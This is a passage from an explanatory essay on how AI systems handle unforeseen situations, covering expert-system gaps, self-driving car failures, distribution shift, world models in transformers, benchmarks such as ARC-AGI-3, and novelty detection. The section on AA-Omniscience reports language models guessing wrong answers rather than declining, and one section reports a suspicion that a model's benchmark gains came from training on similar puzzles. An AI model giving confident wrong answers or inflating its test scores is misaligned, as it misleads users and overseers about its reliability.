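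Unlike the other four systems, the cars signaled their difficulty by requesting help and stopping. This was probably safer than guessing, but a stopped car can be a hazard when hundreds of drivers are trying to cross an intersection without working traffic lights. Another Fortune article (2025) cites Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who found the scale of the disruption concerning.

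Stanford CIS also reports that Waymo's cars recently failed to stop for school buses and failed to detect a stowaway in the trunk. Drivers are routinely taught to stop for school buses, so failing to do so suggests an engineering fault. A person hiding in the trunk is more like the potato in the tailpipe, a problem designers are unlikely to anticipate.

### Comparison with the expert systems

The expert systems had the same kinds of gap, and most of their failures were silent too. The main difference is how many people a failure affected at once. MYCIN's cholera advice would have harmed one patient at a time, and only when someone entered such a case. The pandemics, the forced sales and the power cut affected many users of a system at the same moment, which left little chance to learn from the first failure before the others followed. The Uber crash was more like the MYCIN case, because the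 gap existed every night but mattered only when somebody crossed in front of the car.

| Case | What was missing | Type of gap | How the system responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, cholera | Illness and death | Variable | Recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else |
| MYCIN, unlisted bacterium | The name of the organism | Value | Displayed "unrecognized response" |
| Diagnostic program, 17-year-old with a heart infection | The rarity of lung cancer at that age | Relation | Ranked lung cancer first |
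| Google Flu Trends, 2009 | A change in what sick people searched for | Relation | Reported almost no extra illness |
| Epic Sepsis Model, 2020 | COVID-19 | Variable | Issued 43% more alerts for 35% fewer patients |
| Hedge funds, 2007 | Other funds' holdings | Variable | Treated the losses as practically impossible |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Crossing away from a crosswalk | Value | Predicted the wrong path until 1.2 seconds before impact |
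| Waymo cars, 2025 | Many cars needing help at once | Relation | Stopped and waited for an answer |

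## Does learning from very large amounts of data remove the weakness?

In most of the systems described so far, people chose what the model could represent. A neural network instead learns which patterns in its input to represent, without anyone specifying them. It consists of many layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step to bring the network's output closer to the right answer, such as the next word of a text.

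Learning from very large amounts of data fills many of the gaps that troubled expert systems. MYCIN had no term for death, but the text that large language models learn from mentions it often, and also covers cholera, rusty cars and potatoes in tailpipes. Much of the common sense that Lenat's team typed in by hand is in that text. But a model can still lack facts that are missing from its data. A network trained in 2019 could have combined "new", "virus" and "lungs", but it had no data on how COVID-19 progresses.

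### What the learning guarantee covers

The standard theoretical reason for trusting a trained system is a theorem about error rates. It belongs to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. In a simple version, a learner chooses among N hypotheses after seeing n examples, which come independently from a single source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h then satisfies

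error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where error(h) is the share of new cases from the same source that h gets wrong. With a million hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.029. A hypothesis that was wrong on 1% of the training examples will therefore be wrong on at most 3.9% of new cases, unless the examples were unusually misleading.

This version is useless for a large network. With 1.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each and 91 million training examples, the last term is more than 9, which allows an error rate of over 900%. Developers instead measure errors on examples they kept out of training. The finished network then counts as a single hypothesis, so N = 1, and with 10,000 such examples the last term falls to 0.012.

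Both calculations assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. When they come from a different source, the change is called distribution shift. Suppose a system handles every case correctly except for one kind, which it always gets wrong and which makes up 1% of the data. If that kind grows to 40% of the cases in use, the error rate rises from 1% to 40%, even though the original measurement was correct. Collecting more data from the old source makes that measurement more precise but does not prevent the rise.

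### Taxi rides with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues produced such a shift on purpose. They generated routes through Manhattan between pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides, and wrote each route as a list of turns. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. For trips not in the training data, 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

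The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

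The shortest routes had about 38 turns on average, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn gives roughly a third of the rides at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by nearly as much, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. Shortest routes never include recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain many odd turns.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the second network's routes implied. Some of its streets had impossible orientations, and some passed over others as flyovers. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

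Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and concluded instead that it had formed a vocabulary of intersections and streets from lists of turns alone, and used it to navigate. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from a distinct pattern of internal activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the patterns to replace the taxi's position with an intersection next to its destination, the network usually chose the turn that would have reached the destination from there.

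The network made errors when it failed to track the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with the same 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap. The pattern for the taxi's true position is normally the strongest, but it weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The pattern for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map.

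Detours create the same conditions in a ride. When Beckmann and colleagues forced the network to take the legal turn it rated least likely three times out of four, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides. Strengthening the signal for the true position, or removing the interference, made illegal turns much less likely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already adjusted the original test so that trips required no longer planning than the training data, because planning failures could be mistaken for errors in the map.

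Unlike MYCIN in the cholera case, the taxi network had the terms it needed, but it could work out its position reliably only in conditions that were common in training. None of these tests changed the streets. A new bridge would be an unknown unknown for this network, because its input cannot represent one.

### Orbits without gravity

A network may also predict well without forming the concept that a later task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the network had represented Newton's mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to work out the remaining forces.

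The network predicted the forces badly. The formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one part of the data to another. Vafa and colleagues infer that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of a single law. They found something similar in the board game Othello, where networks tended to group different boards together if the same moves were legal next.

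The training task did not require a concept of force. Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits almost perfectly decades before Newton explained them, and a network that only has to predict positions can likewise learn the pattern of an orbit without learning the force behind it. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the concept of gravity did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens, the small units of data such networks process.

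The taxi and orbit networks show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a model that works under new conditions. But they were small by current standards and each learned only one subject, so they are much weaker evidence about systems trained on text, images and computer code from nearly every field.

### Typos and overlooked details

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on eight existing tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and altered the questions without changing the right answers. Some versions had typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question, or added context such as a persona. Others were paraphrased by another language model. In a check of samples, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

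The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Language model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Padding around the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

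Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from wording. Suppose a language model answers two questions, each worded ten ways. If it gets every version of one right and every version of the other wrong, all the variation comes from the questions' difficulty. If it gets five versions of each right, all the variation comes from the wording. Wording accounted for about half of the variation for most of the freely downloadable models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but the average drop caused by the worst word changes only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

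These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with little of its reasoning ability enabled, so the figures may overstate the problem in the best systems of late 2026. The losses are also modest. MYCIN rejected any organism name it did not recognize, while Claude Opus 4.5 still correctly answered most of the garbled questions it would otherwise have got right. Typos are also common in ordinary text, so they are hardly unforeseen. Still, the study shows that right answers can depend on features of a question unrelated to its meaning.

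A test of newer systems found a larger gap. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, tests what people pick up from a scene without being told, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room holds unspoken authority. According to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), it has 522 questions about images and video clips. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 AI models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and the median score was 30.9%.

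The developers analyzed more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% of them to missed visual details and only 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. As in many of the expert systems' failures, the reasoning was mostly sound but the description left out relevant facts.

### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that large systems can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture is, roughly, that in any network that cannot be split by removing one link, some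 collection of loops uses every link exactly twice.

In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Nobody had found these solutions before, so they were not in the training data. Such systems can therefore do more than retrieve or lightly adapt what people have already written.

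Mathematics is a favorable setting, however. The unit distance conjecture is stated in terms of points, distances and counts, so what the problem is about is fixed in advance. Somebody can check a finished proof, so failed attempts waste only computing time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current systems can automate a field if their training covers it well and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions. The software in Uber's test car had no complete description of what could happen on the road, and it could not try again after a failure.

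AI models have also succeeded in fields without formal proofs. Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6% and ahead of most systems built specifically to control robots.

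### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test aimed at unfamiliar tasks. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of colored cells. The player receives no instructions and must discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

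The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions / system's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A system that needs ten times as many actions as this person gets 1%, so a very low score can mean slow progress as well as failure. People solved all 135 games, while every leading AI system scored below 1% in March.

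| 2026 | System | Standard setup | Setup that preserves earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July that he was struck that the kind of system that refutes Erdős conjectures could do so badly at games people find reasonably easy. He also noted that systems would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, which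 is roughly what happened.

Part of the early weakness came from systems losing their earlier reasoning. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that a system saves, while an alternative setup also preserves its reasoning from previous turns. OpenAI gives the example of a game in which no leading system had got past the first level in official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved. The low scores therefore made working out new rules look harder for these systems than it was.

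### Wider coverage or new concepts?

One explanation for this progress is that training data now covers so much that fewer situations are unforeseen. Another is that the systems can form new concepts when a task requires them. The difference matters most for events that no training data could include. Scores would rise under either explanation, so deciding between them takes other kinds of evidence.

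If coverage by training data explains the progress, models should score lower on unfamiliar combinations of rules than on familiar ones that people find equally hard. Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzles, Witness, allows a small comparison of this kind. The Decoder reports that in a puzzle built from common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, the model scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This result favors the coverage explanation, but it comes from a single game, and stronger systems have appeared since.

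Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much larger there than on Witness. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although his test cannot identify the data Anthropic used. Similar training appears to have happened with two earlier ARC tests, which represent colors by numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used the correct code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt had not mentioned it. If the gains came from forming concepts, they should be about as large on formats that no developer had seen.

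The best evidence for concept formation is how the systems played the games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and devised its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections. MYCIN, Pathfinder and Google Flu Trends could not do this, because their models changed only when people changed them.

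But the concepts involved were familiar. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 limited the games to basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents with goals, so that no player would need special knowledge. Reflection equations are in standard geometry textbooks. The runs show that a system can quickly build a new model from concepts it already has, but not that it can form a concept that was absent from its training. In many cases, combining existing concepts is enough. The potato in the tailpipe is an ordinary object in an unusual place, so a system can think of it if it can represent potatoes and tailpipes and consider the combination.

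A more decisive experiment would remove a concept from the training data and then set tasks that require it. This is nearly impossible with web-scale text, which contains traces of every common idea, but it is feasible with networks like the one for taxi routes. For example, researchers could train a network on cities without toll roads and then let it drive in a city that has them. If a pattern for "toll road" appeared inside the network, guided its choice of route and carried over to a third city, the network would have formed the concept. A network that had only memorized which streets to avoid would have to start again in the third city. The orbit network failed a roughly similar test, because what it learned about force in some solar systems did not carry over to others.

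Mathematics may offer a substitute test for the largest systems. Proofs sometimes introduce new definitions. If a new definition from an AI-written proof later helped solve unrelated problems, its usefulness would be hard to explain by the coverage of the training data alone. The ARC Prize Foundation plans another test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, which Faisal describes as aimed at tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

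### Joining learned models to logic

Some researchers want to combine learned vocabularies with explicit rules. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) observes that PAC learning justifies trusting a language model's prose to be fluent, but not to be true. He proposes combining such models with Robust Logic, his system for reasoning with rules that are uncertain because a program learned them from data.

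Before training, a program would analyze the text and add markers that make relationships explicit. In Valiant's example, Bob insults Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue takes revenge on Bob. The word "Bob" would get a marker for "one who insults", and "Joe" would get markers for "one who is insulted" and "one who is liked". From many such passages, the language model could learn a rule about when people take revenge. Valiant shows that with these markers, an important class of rules becomes learnable in a reasonable amount of computing time. When several people in a passage have the same relationship, however, the markers do not always show who is paired with whom.

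A MYCIN rule of the form "If A, then B" can be true even if B has many other causes, but a rule in Robust Logic has to be roughly an equivalence. Its left side must therefore list enough different conditions to cover most of the cases in which B occurs. Rule 3 in the car example stated that the list of causes was complete. The corresponding claim in Robust Logic is statistical and can be tested on the training data.

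Robust Logic also limits how errors build up along a chain of reasoning. If two rules are each right in 90% of cases, both are right in at least 80%, because their errors together can affect no more than 20%. With five such rules the guarantee falls to 50%, and with ten it disappears, so a long chain needs very accurate rules.

Case and Danger tried a cruder combination on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describes a program without a neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle's examples. The program solved 13% of a public set of puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Together with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. This shows that the two methods complement each other, though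 the 2026 winner scored much higher, at 91.25%.

Valiant's proposal addresses faulty reasoning and made-up facts more than unforeseen situations. His rules use a fixed set of attributes, which correspond to a language model's tokens. That set is far larger than MYCIN's vocabulary, but a rule can still use only the relationships that the text analysis has marked. He also gives the 80% figure only "assuming some stability on the probability distribution", so it may not hold if the distribution shifts.

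## Can a system notice that its model no longer fits, and what should it do then?

A system that lacks a concept it needs may still do less harm if it detects that something is wrong. MYCIN did so, displaying "unrecognized response", but only because the physician had typed a name that was not on its list. In most of the other failures, every input fitted the system's vocabulary, so a warning would have had to come from the pattern of inputs. Researchers have looked for such warnings since the 1970s, first in probabilistic models and later in neural networks.

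### Surprising findings

A low probability alone is a poor sign that a model no longer fits. Every sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so an alarm that goes off below one in 100,000 would go off every time.

In 1976 J. D. F. Habbema proposed a surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all possible sets of findings that are no more probable than the actual one. According to *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990), he suggested raising an alarm when the total falls below a threshold between 1% and 10%. All sequences of fair coin tosses of a given length are equally probable, so their index is 100% and there is no alarm. The index can take a lot of computing, because thirty yes-or-no findings can combine in over a billion ways and it may require checking them all.

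Jensen and colleagues wanted something a Bayesian network could calculate quickly. Findings that come from one coherent case should support each other, so they should occur together more often than they would by coincidence. The conflict measure tests this:

conf(x₁, …, xₙ) = log₂ [P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)].

A positive value is a sign of possible conflict. The table shows the measure for the car from the first section, calculated with the version of the network that leaves out the 1% for unlisted causes.

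| What the driver has found | Product of the separate probabilities | Joint probability | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead engine, meter at half | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| The same, and dirty plugs | 0.14% | 2.3% | −4.1 |
| The same, and clean plugs | 3.3% | 0.0019% | 10.8 |

On the morning with the potato in the tailpipe (the last row), the measure gives a clear warning, but only after the driver has taken out the plugs. In the first row, the model already assigns dirty plugs a probability near 1, and the conflict is slight and would be the same if the plugs really were dirty.

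Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for medical diagnosis. They asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, for a complete set of normal findings for a thumb muscle. To their surprise, the findings had a conflict of 23.3, which they traced to one region of the network. Andreassen then realized that he had given them 200 microvolts for a measurement that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

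The error was in the data, but the measure cannot distinguish data errors from model errors. A network for monitoring pregnancy through blood tests might show the same conflict whether a laboratory made a mistake or the blood came from a man.

A conflict can also come from a rare case that the model does cover. Jensen and colleagues return to Mr. Holmes, whose burglar alarm is now sounding while a seismometer in his house registers no vibration at all, not even footsteps. The conflict is 4.5. Suppose the network includes floods, with a probability of one in 1,000. A hypothesis H can explain the conflict away if

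log₂ [P(H | findings) / P(H)] > conf.

For a flood, the left side is 5.6, which means the findings have made a flood nearly 50 times as probable as before. When Holmes looks out of the window and sees pouring rain, the probability rises to 84%. If the network had no variable for floods, he would have the warning but no explanation for it.

### Crude rival models

Laskey showed that the conflict measure compares the model with a rival in which all the findings are independent. The rival is implausible, but it tends to fit better than the real model when the findings conflict with one another. It can therefore replace the full description of failure that her formula requires, which the model's builder lacks.

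She proposed that builders write other crude rival models, which she called straw models, for the ways they suspect a model might fail. One kind removes the link between a variable and its causes. In the car example, a straw model in which the meter reading does not depend on the fuel level would fit better when the needle has jammed.

These rivals seldom cause large false alarms. If the model is right, the chance that a rival gives the evidence more than 2ᴷ times the model's probability is less than 2⁻ᴷ. This is because the rival's probabilities for all the observations where this happens add up to at most 1. The model's probabilities for them are less than 2⁻ᴷ times as large, so they add up to less than 2⁻ᴷ. If the car model were right, a conflict as high as 10.8 would therefore occur on fewer than one morning in 1,700.

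Small positive conflict values are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't fit. Laskey constructed an example in which the model is correct but the conflict is above zero 55% of the time. The guarantee also requires choosing the rival model before seeing the evidence, since anyone can write a model that predicts the evidence perfectly afterward. The guarantee limits only false alarms, and whether the rival detects a real failure depends on whether the builder had some idea of how the model would fail.

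### Insects, leaves and twigs

Learned classifiers have a similar problem. Dietterich and his colleagues at Oregon State University trained a vision system to identify freshwater stream insects, whose populations indicate the health of the water. It learned to recognize 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies and did well on test images of them. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so the system would assign even a leaf to one of the 54 groups.

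The group tried rejecting images the classifier was unsure about. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects as novel and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects as familiar. With error rates this high, most alarms are false when novel items are rare. If 10 of 1,000 items are novel, a 20% error rate produces 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only 4% of the alarms are correct.

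In another test, Dietterich trained a separate detector on the letters A and B and checked whether it would reject C through Z. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

Those results date from 2017 or earlier. Later studies usually report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher novelty score to a randomly chosen novel item than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compares several methods on standard collections of photographs. One treats an image as novel if the network's highest score for any known category is low. Another, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far the image's features lie from those typical of each known category.

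| Collection (known and novel categories) | Highest category score | Distance from known categories |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 and 4) | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 and 10) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, easier novelties (1,000 and 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, harder novelties (1,000 and 1,000) | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Two years later, *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gave a range of 0.73 to 0.91 for the first method, so detection was useful but far from reliable. Novelties that resemble something familiar are the hardest to detect, because a network tends to classify them as the similar known category with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

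Many published tests train a network on one collection of images and then present it with a completely different one. Dietterich (2021) objects that a system trained to read postal codes is unlikely to suddenly receive pictures of clothes. Detecting new categories among the usual ones is a harder and more realistic problem.

### Missing the familiar instead of seeing the new

The distance method does surprisingly badly, since one would expect a new kind of object to lie far from the known ones. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to training, which creates features that respond to patterns useful for telling the known categories apart, such as the shape of a dog's ear. The score for a category is a weighted sum of these features. A new kind of object activates few of them, so all its scores are low. According to the familiarity hypothesis, the network detects novelty mainly through the absence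 of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. It classes an elephant as new because the head doesn't match anything known, not because of the trunk and tusks.

Several measurements support this. In one network, known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for novel objects. Dietterich and Guyer also blurred the objects in a set of photographs to identify which features responded to the object rather than the background. In the novel image with the lowest score, about 83% of the shortfall came from features that normally respond to a known object and count in favor of its category.

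The hypothesis also predicts when detectors will fail. If something hides part of a familiar object, the object loses familiar features and looks novel. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The opposite error occurs when a picture contains both a familiar and a novel object, because the familiar one is enough to produce a high score. An elephant with wings would still pass as an elephant, and a car with a potato in its tailpipe would presumably still pass as a car.

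One remedy is to train the network on more categories than its task requires. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 categories in addition to the 10 it had to recognize, its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89. This is a reason to expect better detection from systems trained on very large and varied data. Dietterich's example is the Onewheel, a kind of electric skateboard. Such a system, even if it has never seen a Onewheel, should have features that can represent it and distinguish it from familiar objects.

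### When detection can be learned

Better features might not be enough, because there are mathematical limits on what any detector can learn. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied these limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, using the theory of PAC learning from the previous section. Their learner trains only on familiar data, then has to separate familiar items from novel ones in a mixture. Detection counts as learnable if one method, given enough familiar examples, comes close to the lowest error rate its hypotheses allow, whatever familiar and novel data it faces. They proved that no method can do this if every combination of familiar and novel data is possible.

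The main obstacle is that familiar and new situations can produce the same data. Suppose an engine makes a certain noise in 10% of cases with a familiar fault and 50% of cases with a new one. If new faults make up 1% of all cases, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the noise comes from a familiar fault, and the detector should not raise an alarm. If they make up half of all cases, the odds are 5 to 1 that the fault is new, and it should. The right rule depends on how common new faults are, which a system cannot learn from training data that contains none.

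Detection can be impossible even without overlap. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an item that falls into one could be an unusual familiar case or something new, since both fit the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, shows that for a standard type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. It also identifies more favorable cases, such as images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. It recommends designing detectors for particular settings rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

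Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel items is not sufficient, but prove that detection is learnable if novel items always lie more than some fixed distance from familiar ones. Their method then amounts to accepting an item only if it lies within that distance of a training example. It never accepts a novel item, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. If that region is unlimited in size, the number of examples needed may have no upper limit. They suggest that detectors work in practice because real data often have helpful properties like this.

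The designer still has to find a distance measure that places novel things far from familiar ones. The distance method's poor results show that a network's own features often don't provide one, since many novel images land among the known categories.

Detection is easier when the system can wait for more data. Dietterich describes change-point detection, which compares the most recent observations with an equal number of earlier ones. Even the detector with 20% errors could be useful for this. It would raise about 40 alarms among 200 familiar items, and that number would rarely vary by more than a dozen by chance. If 30% of the items became novel, the number would rise to about 76. The operator would know that something had changed, but not which items were new. The system would already have processed all 200 items by then, a delay that is acceptable for counting insects but not for driving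 a car.

### How often language models guess

A language model can reply that it doesn't know, but many tests reward it for guessing. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average, while declining to answer gains nothing. To remove this incentive, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves refusals at zero, so the same guess would lose half a point on average.

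The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

The rate of guessing does not show how far to trust a model's answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. It guessed on 20 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, a rate of 50%. Another model answers 10 correctly and 9 wrongly and declines 81, so its rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Yet 25% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 47% of the second's. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable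 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 67%.

The test also covers only known unknowns, because each question asks for a definite fact that the model may lack. Recognizing that a date is unknown is easier than recognizing that a diagnosis has left out the tailpipe. A low rate of guessing is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognize an unforeseen situation.

### After the alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to give no answer. Suppose a wrong identification costs $500 and sending a specimen to an expert costs $25. Declining to answer then costs less on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. But the estimate of that chance usually comes from the same model that may have failed.

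A machine that is already moving cannot just decline to act, so it needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can stop, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut, but whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. Choosing the fallback in advance means assuming that it will be safe in situations nobody has described. False alarms also trigger the fallback when it isn't needed. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent this, but it also postponed the response to a real danger.

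The system can call a person, who has a larger vocabulary than the model, but that person must be available and understand what is happening. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* cites the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo. By Dietterich's account, the autopilot had been compensating for ice on the aircraft without the pilots' knowledge, then had to hand back control when it could no longer compensate. People may also trust the machine too much. A Patriot missile system once misidentified a returning British fighter jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who were new to the equipment, trusted the identification and fired, killing two people.

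In the same talk, Dietterich graded the state of research on autonomous systems much higher for detecting problems than for responding to them. He gave it an A for keeping track of the situation, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising a solution. For teams of people and machines, his grades on the same four tasks were C, C, D and D.

### Planning for a limited amount of error

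A system can also prepare for errors in its model before it detects any, by choosing plans that still work if some of the model's figures are wrong. Dietterich points out that ordinary optimization does the reverse. It often chooses a plan at the limits of what the model allows, where a small error does the most damage.

Robust optimization treats the choice as a game against an adversary who sets the uncertain figures as badly as possible within given ranges. Like the maximin rule for sets of distributions, it guards against the worst case and can lead to very poor plans. A common remedy is to give the adversary a budget, which limits the total error across all the figures.

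For example, suppose a driver can reach the airport by train, which always takes 75 minutes, or by five roads in a row, each of which normally takes 10 minutes but may take up to 20. The roads normally take 50 minutes in total. An adversary with no limit on its total delay would slow every road and make the drive 100 minutes long, so the driver would take the train. If the adversary has a budget of only 20 minutes of total delay, the roads take at most 70 minutes and are the better choice. With a budget of 25 minutes, the two plans have the same worst-case time. Trying different budgets shows how much speed the driver gives up for each extra bit of safety.

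A similar approach judges a plan by its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. In an example from Dietterich, choosing the plan with the best average over the worst 10% of outcomes raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94, but sacrificed some very good outcomes. Chow and colleagues proved that this also protects against errors in the model. The chosen plan is the best one against an adversary who can multiply the model's probabilities by a total factor of at most 10 along any course of events.

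Both methods cover only the kinds of error that the designer has described. The driver's adversary can slow the traffic, but cannot close a bridge or cancel the train. The other adversary can make a listed disaster ten times as likely, but a disaster that the model leaves out has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by ten.

### Several methods instead of one

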